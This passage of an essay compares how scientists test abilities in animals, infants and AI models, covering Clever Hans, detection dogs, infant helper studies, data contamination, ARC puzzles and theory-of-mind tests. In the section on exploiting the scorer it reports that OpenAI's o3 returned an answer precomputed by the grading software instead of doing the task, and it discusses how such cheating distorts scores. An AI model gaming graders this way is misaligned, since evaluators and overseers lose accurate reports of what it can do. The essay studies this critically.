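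Buckner has since extended the idea to artificial neural networks. If a language model makes a mistake multiplying two six-digit numbers without writing down any steps, we can't conclude that it can't do arithmetic, because most people would make mistakes too. Giving people the same task under the same conditions lets us compare the model with actual human performance instead of an idealised human, though people may still do better.

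### What practitioners think

In *Interpretations without justification*, Mercado (2016) suspected that some comparative psychologists would be surprised to learn that philosophers had rejected the Canon as a way of choosing between explanations. Two surveys have since collected researchers' views on the Canon.

*The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) reports a survey sent in January 2021 to about 1,000 authors from six journals, of whom 210 completed it. Of these, 38.6% agreed somewhat and 31.9% strongly that the Canon is important for interpreting results. Their written comments were more cautious. Thirty supported parsimony in some form, and 16 criticised the Canon or qualified their support. One researcher thought a species' place on the evolutionary tree was often a better guide.

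The same survey found that 84% of researchers believed they could often or always set aside their biases and test animals fairly. Most (86%) said the claims they submit for publication are appropriate, but 56% thought other researchers tend to claim more than their data support. These answers can't all be right, unless the people who overclaim were less likely to respond. Dacey cites evidence that people who consider themselves objective show more social bias, so the researchers' confidence is not reassuring.

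In *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues (2025) asked more than 200 comparative psychologists what the Canon means to them. Halina reports that these scientists do not seem to use it to separate associative from cognitive explanations, although published discussions often do. According to *Morgan's ghosts*, the survey shows that researchers still value the Canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. However, one survey can only show that researchers are flexible now, which is not enough to establish a change. The results still weaken some of the philosophers' criticism, because many practitioners do not follow the strict rule the philosophers attack.

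### Believing and acting

A sceptical default may appeal to people partly because they believe over-attribution does more harm than under-attribution. Greater harm could justify caution in acting on an attribution, but it does not change how probable the attribution is.

Let *q* be the probability that an animal has the capacity. Acting on the attribution incurs a cost *C*ₒ if the animal lacks the capacity, and declining to act on it incurs a cost *C*ᵤ if the animal has it. The expected costs are (1 − *q*)·*C*ₒ for acting and *q*·*C*ᵤ for declining. Acting is therefore the better choice when

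*q* > *C*ₒ / (*C*ₒ + *C*ᵤ)

If over-attribution is three times as bad as under-attribution, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In the opening example, a pass on the basic test raised the probability to 0.63. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.37 × 3, or 1.11, against 0.63 for declining, so declining is better. A pass on the test with a control raised the probability to 0.87. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.13 × 3, or 0.39, against 0.87 for declining, so acting is better.

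At a probability of 0.63, someone can reasonably think that a dog probably has an ability and still refuse to rely on it. But she would be wrong to say that the dog lacks the ability, because by her own figures that is probably false.

The harm from each error depends on the decision as well as the animal. If a rescue team relies on a dog to remember where someone disappeared and the dog can't, that person may die. For an owner who hides chocolate in a cupboard while her dog watches, underestimating the dog's memory is the more dangerous error, because chocolate is poisonous to dogs. If she considers underestimating it nine times as harmful as overestimating it, her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. A prior of 0.30 is above that threshold, so she should lock the cupboard without waiting for a test.

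### The same dispute about AI

Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers trying to counter hype about language technology had made misleading or false claims about its limits. Some cited a 2017 demonstration of failures in question-answering programs as though it also applied to newer and much better ones. Bowman feared that such claims would make researchers less credible when they warned of present harms, and would leave people unprepared for more capable systems. The programs he discussed are now obsolete, but researchers can make the same mistake whenever developers replace a model before its failures are published.

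The linguist Emily Bender defends a strong form of scepticism. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. If they are right, high test scores must have an explanation other than understanding, whichever explanation is the default. Critics dispute whether form carries so little information about meaning. The argument also applies less directly to models that learn from images as well as text.

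Millière and Rathkopf reject a presumption in either direction. They also object to *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks a competence because it works differently from a person.

AI developers sometimes act as though a dangerous capability is present without claiming that it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards under company policy, but it could not rule this out. Suppose that missing such a capability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that safeguards are again justified when its probability is above 0.10. Starting from the illustrative prior of 0.30, a failure on the basic test would lower the probability to just under 0.10,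 barely enough to justify removing the safeguards. A failure on the test with heavy task demands would lower it only to 0.24, and the safeguards should stay. To justify removing them, a developer needs a test that a capable model would rarely fail.

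## Controls that remove false credit from animals and infants

Suppose a dog keeps choosing the box in which it saw someone hide a piece of sausage. It may remember where the sausage went, or it may smell it. An experimenter can control for smell by putting an identical piece, out of the dog's reach, in every other box. A dog that remembers should still choose correctly, while a dog that relies on smell should do no better than chance.

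### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with methods used in elementary schools. Hans answered questions mainly by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, identify musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Many people suspected a secret signal, but Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. One of them, the traveller and zoologist Schillings, was sceptical at first but soon got correct answers himself.

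In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to investigate Hans. According to Stumpf's introduction to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), they aimed only to decide whether von Osten was using tricks. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and nobody saw a signal. Their report ruled out deliberate signals and unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended further study. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think.

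Even thirteen observers can miss a signal if they do not know what it looks like. Any signal would have to come from a person who knew the answer, so Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran each test twice, once with a questioner who knew the answer and once when nobody present knew it. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

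| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or sulky horse would have done badly at both. He also had to account for bystanders who knew the answers. When he asked Hans which weekday certain dates fell on, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and the groom, who was present, turned out to have known those four answers.

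Hans depended on people who knew the answer, but it was not yet clear how. Von Osten believed Hans's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question someone only spoke inwardly. Pfungst found that he could get correct answers without asking the question at all, even in his head. He then tested sight by fitting Hans with large blinders. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he got 6% of 35 answers right, and when he could, he got 89% of 56 right. In another 11 trials, Hans struggled so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded.

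An earlier pair of blinders had been too small to always block Hans's view. While wearing them, he answered correctly in 24% of the 25 trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 trials when Pfungst was unsure whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen. This would have raised Hans's score for unseen trials to about 53%, making it look as though he did not need to see the questioner.

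Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. People who had just asked a question leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly, and he stopped. They made both movements without knowing it. Pfungst checked his explanation by making the movements on purpose. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

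Pfungst then took the horse's part himself in the laboratory. 25 people stood beside him one at a time and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. With some people, he could tell whether they had thought of a sum as 3 + 2 or as 2 + 3. Because nearly everyone gives the signal, replacing von Osten with an honest stranger had controlled for fraud but not for unintentional cues.

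People overestimated Hans's arithmetic and underestimated his vision. He could not do arithmetic, but he noticed movements that a circus manager had missed and reacted to them in about 0.3 seconds, reliably from up to three and a half metres away. He had learned by himself which of a person's movements mattered, and he could use this knowledge with people he had just met. Stumpf had not expected the signal to be a movement, partly because supposed experts had led him to believe that horses have poor eyesight.

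Stumpf then made the opposite mistake. In his December 1904 report, he argued that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thinking in Hans, this supported the philosophers who said animals lacked it, at least as far up the scale as hoofed mammals. But Hans could earn his carrots by watching people's heads instead of learning to count, so his lessons were a poor test of whether a horse could learn to.

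### Dogs that search for drugs and explosives

A police dog's handler may have her own idea of where the drugs are. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 dogs and their handlers, who worked in drug detection, explosives detection or both. Each team made two sets of four short searches. The researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was a mistake. In some searches, they put up a piece of paper and falsely told the handlers that it marked the location of a scent. The four conditions were the paper alone, a decoy for the dog (food or a toy) alone, both, and neither.

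In 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts. The average number was about the same in all four conditions, but in searches with a paper marker, they reported more alerts at the marker than elsewhere. The markers, which meant something only to the handlers, influenced where alerts occurred more than the food and toys did.

According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, 123 of the searches, or 85%, produced at least one alert. This directly measures *f*, the pass rate when there is nothing to find. With *f* at 0.85, an alert would raise the probability that drugs are present from 0.30 to only 0.34, even if the dog never missed a real target. Police dogs may be more reliable in ordinary work, since the researchers had encouraged the handlers to expect a find.

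The handlers may have cued their dogs or reported alerts that the dogs never gave, much as the students in the previous experiments saw what they expected in videos of pigs and hens. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, point out that Lit and colleagues recorded the handlers' calls rather than the dogs' behavior. In their own study, DeChant and colleagues filmed 59 teams, 20 professional and 39 amateur, searching three areas, the last one empty. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and the rest nothing.

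False alerts were about equally common in both groups. In the empty area, 40% of the professional handlers and 51% of the amateurs called one. However, the two groups also gave similar ratings afterwards of how strongly they had expected to find something there. Many teams had missed a target in an earlier area, so a handler who knew there were two might well have expected another. The instructions do not seem to have changed handlers' beliefs, so the experiment shows little about the effect of those beliefs.

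### Apes and dogs that use words

In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace led a project at Columbia University in which people raised a chimpanzee, Nim, and taught him signs from American Sign Language. Nim often combined signs in a regular order, such as putting *more* before the thing he wanted, which looked like a simple grammar. Terrace, Petitto, Sanders and Bever analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) and concluded at first that memorised phrases could not explain the regularities.

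The researchers who taught the chimpanzee Nim to sign first thought he was making sentences. They changed their minds after studying videotapes that showed his teachers as well. Most of what Nim signed followed a prompt from his teacher, and he interrupted his teachers far more than a child interrupts an adult. A written list of Nim's signs could not have shown this because it left out what the teachers signed.

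The videotapes are weaker evidence than Pfungst's trials because nobody removed the prompts to see what Nim would do without them. They are also more relevant to grammar than to vocabulary, since a chimpanzee that copies its teacher's sequences may still know what the sign for a banana refers to.

Cues are easier to control for in comprehension tests, because the experimenter can hide the speaker. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues did this in a 1993 study of Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up around spoken English. They gave him 660 spoken requests, many of which asked him to do unusual things with familiar objects. On most trials the speaker was behind a one-way mirror. Kanzi carried out about 72% of the requests correctly. He did no worse when he could not see the speaker, whereas Hans's accuracy had fallen from 89% to 6%.

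More recently, pet owners have posted videos of dogs that press buttons to play recorded words. When a dog runs to the door after its owner presses "outside", it may be responding to her posture or the time of day. In a 2024 study, Amalia Bastos and colleagues tested 59 such dogs, varying whether the owner or a stranger produced the word and whether the dog heard a voice or a button. The dogs tended to respond appropriately to words for playing and going outside in all these cases. This is good evidence that they recognise some words independently of their owner's behaviour, but it does not show what, if anything, they mean when they press the buttons themselves.

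### Helpers and hinderers

Infants can't follow instructions either. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants prefer those who help others to those who hinder them. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the experiment. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched the Climber, a wooden disc with googly eyes, try twice to get up a steep hill and slide back. On its third attempt, either the Helper pushed it up from below or the Hinderer pushed it down from above. After watching both events repeatedly, most infants reached for the Helper. Researchers have argued for nearly two decades about what that choice reveals.

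To test whether infants simply like things that go up, Hamlin and her colleagues replaced the Climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. An infant who liked upward movement should still have preferred the character that pushed the block up, but infants chose the two characters equally often.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed another difference. The Climber bounced when it reached the top, but not when it was hindered. They varied when the Climber bounced and tested 16 ten-month-olds in each condition. Twelve infants chose the Helper when the Climber bounced only after being helped, 12 chose the Hinderer when it bounced only after being hindered, and the infants split evenly when it bounced both times. Parents kept their eyes closed, and the person who offered the characters did not know which was the Helper, so neither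 could have cued the infants as von Osten had cued Hans.

The groups are small, and if infants chose at random, 12 or more of 16 would reach for the predicted character in about 4% of such groups. But chance would rarely produce two such results, one for the Helper and the other for the Hinderer.

Hamlin replied that the infants in Scarf's experiment may not have realised that the Climber wanted to reach the top. In the original videos, the Climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill, but in Scarf's they were loose and gravity pulled them down. Scarf's Climber also moved at a steady speed, without appearing to struggle. If infants saw no goal, neither character would have seemed to help or hinder, and the infants may have responded only to the bouncing. Hamlin showed new groups of infants aged 6 to 11 months the videos from both laboratories, and made new videos that separated gaze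 from bouncing.

| Videos | Climber looks uphill | Climber bounces at the top | Infants who chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin's, from 2007 | Yes | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's | No | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New, without bouncing | Yes | No | 19 of 25 |
| New, with loose pupils | No | Yes | 12 of 25 |

Infants chose the Helper only when the Climber looked uphill, as they should have if they were judging help. If bouncing drove the choice, they should have chosen the Helper in every row except the third. The result also conflicts with Scarf's own finding that 12 of 16 infants in his laboratory chose the Helper when the Climber bounced at the top. But the new videos alone provide only modest evidence, because a gap as large as the one between 19 and 12 out of 25 would appear about 4% of the time if gaze made no difference.

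Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to reproduce a related experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another to open a box. A later review lists their work among the failed replications. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested the hill scenario again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

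In 2024 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a joint replication by 37 laboratories. Some of the 567 infants saw the Climber, and others saw an inanimate object. Of those who saw the Climber, 49% chose the Helper. Melanie Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she recounts the dispute as a model of how scientists should test one another's claims. A preference anywhere near 20 in 24 would have been obvious in a sample that large. Hamlin and Scarf had disagreed about the cause of a preference that infants may not reliably show in this task.

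The infants might still be able to tell helpers from hinderers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked longer at helpers in a different scene involving a ball. The paper suggests that this scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each infant only one choice. If so, the hill test has a low *h*, and infants who can evaluate helpers often fail it. But the ball study is only one positive result, and researchers would need to repeat it on a similar scale to outweigh the result from 37 laboratories.

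### Rivals nobody thought of

The eyeless block that Hamlin and her colleagues used was a sensible control for a preference for upward movement, but it could not rule out an explanation based on bouncing, because the block did not bounce. Some rival explanations are much harder to guess. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes a group of medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers found that the dogs had been getting help from the way people prepared the urine samples, some of which had had a dipstick in them. Keeping the handlers ignorant would not have exposed this, because the cue was in the sample. Daniel Povinelli has raised the deeper problem that a rival explanation may predict the same behaviour in every test of whether chimpanzees understand other minds.

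A control can also make capable animals fail. One way to stop a handler from cueing her dog is to give the dog to someone else. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs detected fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and three did not work for the second handler at all. The dogs were also more distracted and lowered their tails more with the second handler, so they may have done worse because they were uneasy, rather than because their original handler had been cueing them.

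Blinders can bother a horse as well as block its view, so Pfungst had to rule out discomfort as the reason Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Hans also wore blinders in trials where the questioner stepped into view, and in those he got 89% right. Researchers who suspect a dog's handler of cueing it can make a similar comparison by keeping the same handler and changing only whether she knows where the target is.

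## Controls that remove false credit from AI systems

A language model may have seen the test questions before, because developers train these models on a large share of the text that people have put online. That text includes exams, puzzles and psychology experiments, often with the answers. Testers therefore have to control for prior exposure as well as for cues like those Clever Hans followed.

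The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that AI researchers have largely ignored control experiments. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she proposes six principles, most of them from research on animals and infants:

1. Be aware of your own readiness to see human-like minds.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for its rivals.
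3. Vary the test items.
4. Find out how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and value negative results.

The right control depends on which rival explanation the tester has in mind.

| How a model can pass without the capacity | Control |
|---|---|
| It met the question and its answer in training | Write fresh questions |
| It met similar questions and adapts their answers | Alter the question so that the familiar answer is wrong |
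| The question contains a clue to the answer | Remove the information that the capacity would need |
| It exploits the software that marks the answers | Read the record of what it did |

### Questions the model has seen

*Data contamination* means that test questions were in the model's training data. Mitchell says this seems to happen rather often. In 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. Contamination raises *f*, the pass rate among systems that lack the capacity being tested. Using more questions from the same published test doesn't help, because the model may have seen those too.

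Fresh questions rule out contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, but they may also be harder than the old ones. Testers can check by giving both sets to people. Suppose people solve 80% of the old questions and 75% of the new ones, while a model falls from 85% to 55%. If the new questions are about 5 points harder for everyone, the other 25 points of the model's drop need another explanation, and contamination of the old questions is a good candidate.

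A model may also do well on a fresh question because it has seen many like it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*. To detect it, a tester can alter a familiar question so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but a solver that tries to use every number may subtract five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

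People might also do worse on the altered questions. School problems seldom contain useless numbers, so a pupil could reasonably wonder whether the small kiwis count. Having to guess what the question-writer meant may be an auxiliary task demand that lowers *h* as well as *f*. Studies should give people the altered questions too, as Mitchell and Martha Lewis did when they tested letter-string analogies.

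### Clues in the questions

Someone who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question should choose it whether it comes first or last. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of the options could affect scores on multiple-choice tests, including the widely used MMLU. A tester can ask each question twice, with the options in a different order, and give credit only if both answers are right. With four options, a system that guesses at random each time gets credit for about 6% of the questions, instead of the 25% it would get if each question were asked once.

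A more drastic control is to remove information that should be necessary to answer. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied this to a test in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They gave a simple program only the second sentence. It was right about 67% of the time, when it should have been right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "no", so the program could often identify a contradiction without the first sentence.

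Giving a program only one of the two sentences in each question measures how well a system can score by using a shortcut, much as searches of empty rooms measure how often drug dogs give false alarms. This control does not prove that a particular model uses the shortcut, since a model that reads both sentences may understand them. But a score of 67% on the full test is not evidence of understanding if a program can get the same score from one sentence alone.

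### Exploiting the scorer

Some tests give a model a computer and a task that takes many steps, and then a program marks the result. The model may pass without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, described such a case in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. The testers could not have detected this from the score alone, so they had to read the record of the run.

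METR summarises its results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester excludes the cheating runs, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the horizon is above 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is even longer. METR does not consider the June figures robust, and has said that its current tasks can't reliably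 measure horizons above 16 hours.

None of these scoring rules measures the model's competence. Counting every cheat as a failure can lead to under-attribution, because a model that cheats, like a student who copies an answer, might have been able to work it out. Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving cheats out would be fair if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier. A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Pfungst did when he replaced the blinders that were too small. People reading the records also find only the cheating they recognise, and thirteen observers failed to recognise the signals to Clever Hans.

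### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles around concepts he considered nearly innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the original version, which raises the question of whether they use those concepts.

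Mitchell's group investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each about one basic concept such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved only 25% of them. The group's *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, revised for NeurIPS 2026) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and had to give both the finished grid and the rule behind it. People in an earlier study had seen the puzzles as images and also explained their answers.

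The researchers classified a rule as intended if it captured the puzzle's concept, unintended if it fitted the examples without capturing that concept, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. The last three columns of the table give the share of correct answers that came with each kind of rule.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
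| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that appear least often. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours in the row were in a different order. Such rules often relied on the numbers that represented the colours, even though those numbers were supposed to be arbitrary.

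A model may find an answer one way and describe another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated would produce the grid it gave. The rule did so in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence of how the model reached its answers, but not proof, because a rule can match an answer without having caused it.

The comparison with people is less certain. The researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and the human figures in the table leave these out. If none of them was the intended rule, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, because some of those people had written nothing useful. People also saw colours, so they could not use the number codes, and nobody has tested whether they would use them if given the chance. Beger and colleagues accept this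 point, but reply that others had used high scores on the text version to claim that models reason with human-like abstractions.

In a second experiment, which does not depend on stated rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&" without changing the puzzles' logic. In two runs on ARC, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the puzzles with numbers but only 63% and 67% with symbols. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual number codes. Symbols might also be harder for the model to read, which would be an auxiliary task demand. Asking the model to copy grids of symbols would help separate these explanations.

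The same models did far worse when they received the ConceptARC puzzles as images. o3 solved 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Claude solved 7% and stated the rule for 14%, while Gemini solved 6% and stated it for 24%. The models often misread the images, including the size of the grid. Anyone judging by scores alone would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of these concepts on the text version and underestimate it on the images.

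### Using a rule in five ways

Researchers can also check whether a model has grasped a rule by having it use the rule for something else. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave models five further tasks for each of 400 ARC puzzles. The models had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

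Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. The ranking also changed. Kimi solved fewer ordinary puzzles than MiniMax but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often.

Much of this drop could occur even if the models understood the rules. A model that passes each task 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues tested how much the variety of tasks mattered by rerunning GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when the model tried all five tasks once, and in 20.2% when it tried a single task five times. So most of these failures would have appeared without any change of task, which suggests that they come more from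 the model being unreliable than from its understanding of a rule being limited to one use. The model also had to work out the rule again each time, because every task began a new conversation. Nobody gave people the five tasks, so we don't know how consistent they would be.

Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen, and the models passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8% of them. Contamination may explain part of the drop, since Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, a predecessor of GPT-5.4, were reportedly trained on ARC puzzles. But Beger and colleagues also judged the new puzzles harder than the originals. They kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it could solve it, which shows that people can solve the new puzzles but doesn't measure how much harder they are. Without human scores on both sets, nobody can say how much of the drop comes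 from contamination.

### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A child with a theory of mind should say that Sam expects chocolate.

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models solved most stories of this kind, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them as a by-product of learning language. The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon responded by testing small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. This looks like approximate retrieval, because the model gave the familiar answer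 even though the change had made it wrong. The model might instead have failed to infer that a transparent bag shows its contents, which would be an error about the bag and not about how Sam forms beliefs.

Kosinski then made his own test stricter. He added versions of each false-belief story in which the character knew the truth, and gave a model credit only if it got every version right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the stories under this rule, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman's alterations have since become less useful because they are published, and a newer model that passes them may have been trained on them. Publication did not weaken Pfungst's methods for testing horses in this way.

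Story tests can also have doubtful answer keys. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social or moral judgement and including two tests of theory of mind. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. In one question from a test of social support, most people rated a remark as at least somewhat supportive, but the official answer was "unsupportive". Here a model can lose marks for agreeing with most people, or gain them by learning the habits of whoever wrote the key. This matters less for stories like Sam's, which have a clear answer.

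Newer work tests models with games instead of stories. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Humans and models played the employee, who does well by anticipating the employer, a computer program that adapts to the employee's choices. GPT-5 earned an average of 0.53 points a turn, close to the human average of 0.55. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 and shirked on 95% of turns. When instructed to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, GPT-4.1 earned 0.56.

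A player can earn more without predicting better. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the extra instruction, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more. Frequent changes make a player harder to exploit, whatever it believes about the employer, so the score alone is weak evidence of theory of mind.

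Sohail and colleagues got a stronger result from rock-paper-scissors. They used the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual words because language models have known biases in the ordinary version. The opponents were programs, and the most sophisticated one took account of what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. A model of layered reasoning about an opponent also fitted GPT-5's choices better than simpler models of learning from rewards did.

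A player can beat a program by finding the pattern in its moves, without thinking of it as having beliefs. The comparison with simpler models makes the most basic versions of this explanation less likely but can't rule out every version. The games do show that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent's strategy, which it couldn't do by matching a story to a familiar answer. Whether this counts as theory of mind depends partly on whether the term requires representing beliefs or only predicting behavior.

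### Behaviour learned from human writing

When a dog tends its wound, we can treat the behaviour as evidence of pain, because the dog did not learn it from written descriptions and few other explanations are likely. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews point out that we can't reason this way about a language model. Its training text contains many descriptions of how people act and talk when they are in pain, so it can reproduce them whether or not it feels anything. They call this the *gaming problem*, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

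Birch and Andrews were writing about feelings, but the problem also affects evidence of cognitive capacities. If a child explains that her brother will look in the wrong drawer because he didn't see her move the toy, she has probably kept track of what he believes. A model may give the same explanation because people have written many like it, so *f* is higher for the model. In the opening example, where *f* was 0.05, a pass raised the probability of the capacity from 0.30 to 0.87. With an *f* of 0.60, the same pass would have raised it only to 0.36.

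Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests designed for people and develop tests specifically for AI. New tests could avoid assumptions that hold only for people, such as the assumption that nobody has memorised thousands of practice questions. They would not solve the gaming problem if they still relied on behaviour that people have described in writing. Giving up human tests altogether would also make it harder to compare models with people. The ConceptARC study could compare models' rules with people's only by giving both the same puzzles.

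The gaming problem is most serious when the behaviour is only a sign of the capacity, as when a model says that it understands a story, and less serious when the behaviour exercises the capacity. A program can't give correct answers to millions of new sums just by imitating people who do arithmetic, because it has to work out each answer. Similarly, GPT-5 couldn't have outscored people at rock-paper-scissors by copying how they usually play, though it might have drawn on written advice about strategy.

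When a behaviour is only a sign of an underlying ability, researchers could change the training data. For example, they could train a model on text that contains no stories or discussion about false beliefs, then test whether it still explains people's actions by what they believe. If it did, that would be much better evidence of the ability than the same result from a model trained on ordinary text. A failure would be harder to interpret. People mention one another's beliefs in nearly everything they write, so removing every mention might leave too little text for the model to learn to follow a story.

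## Redesigned tests that reveal missed abilities in animals

An animal may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something else prevented it from succeeding. Its hands may not suit the apparatus, it may not be able to see what it needs to see well enough, or it may have little reason to try. It may also be unfamiliar with glass or distracted by the apparatus. The low score looks the same in every case, so a researcher who suspects an obstacle has to remove it and test again.

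### What changed between failure and success

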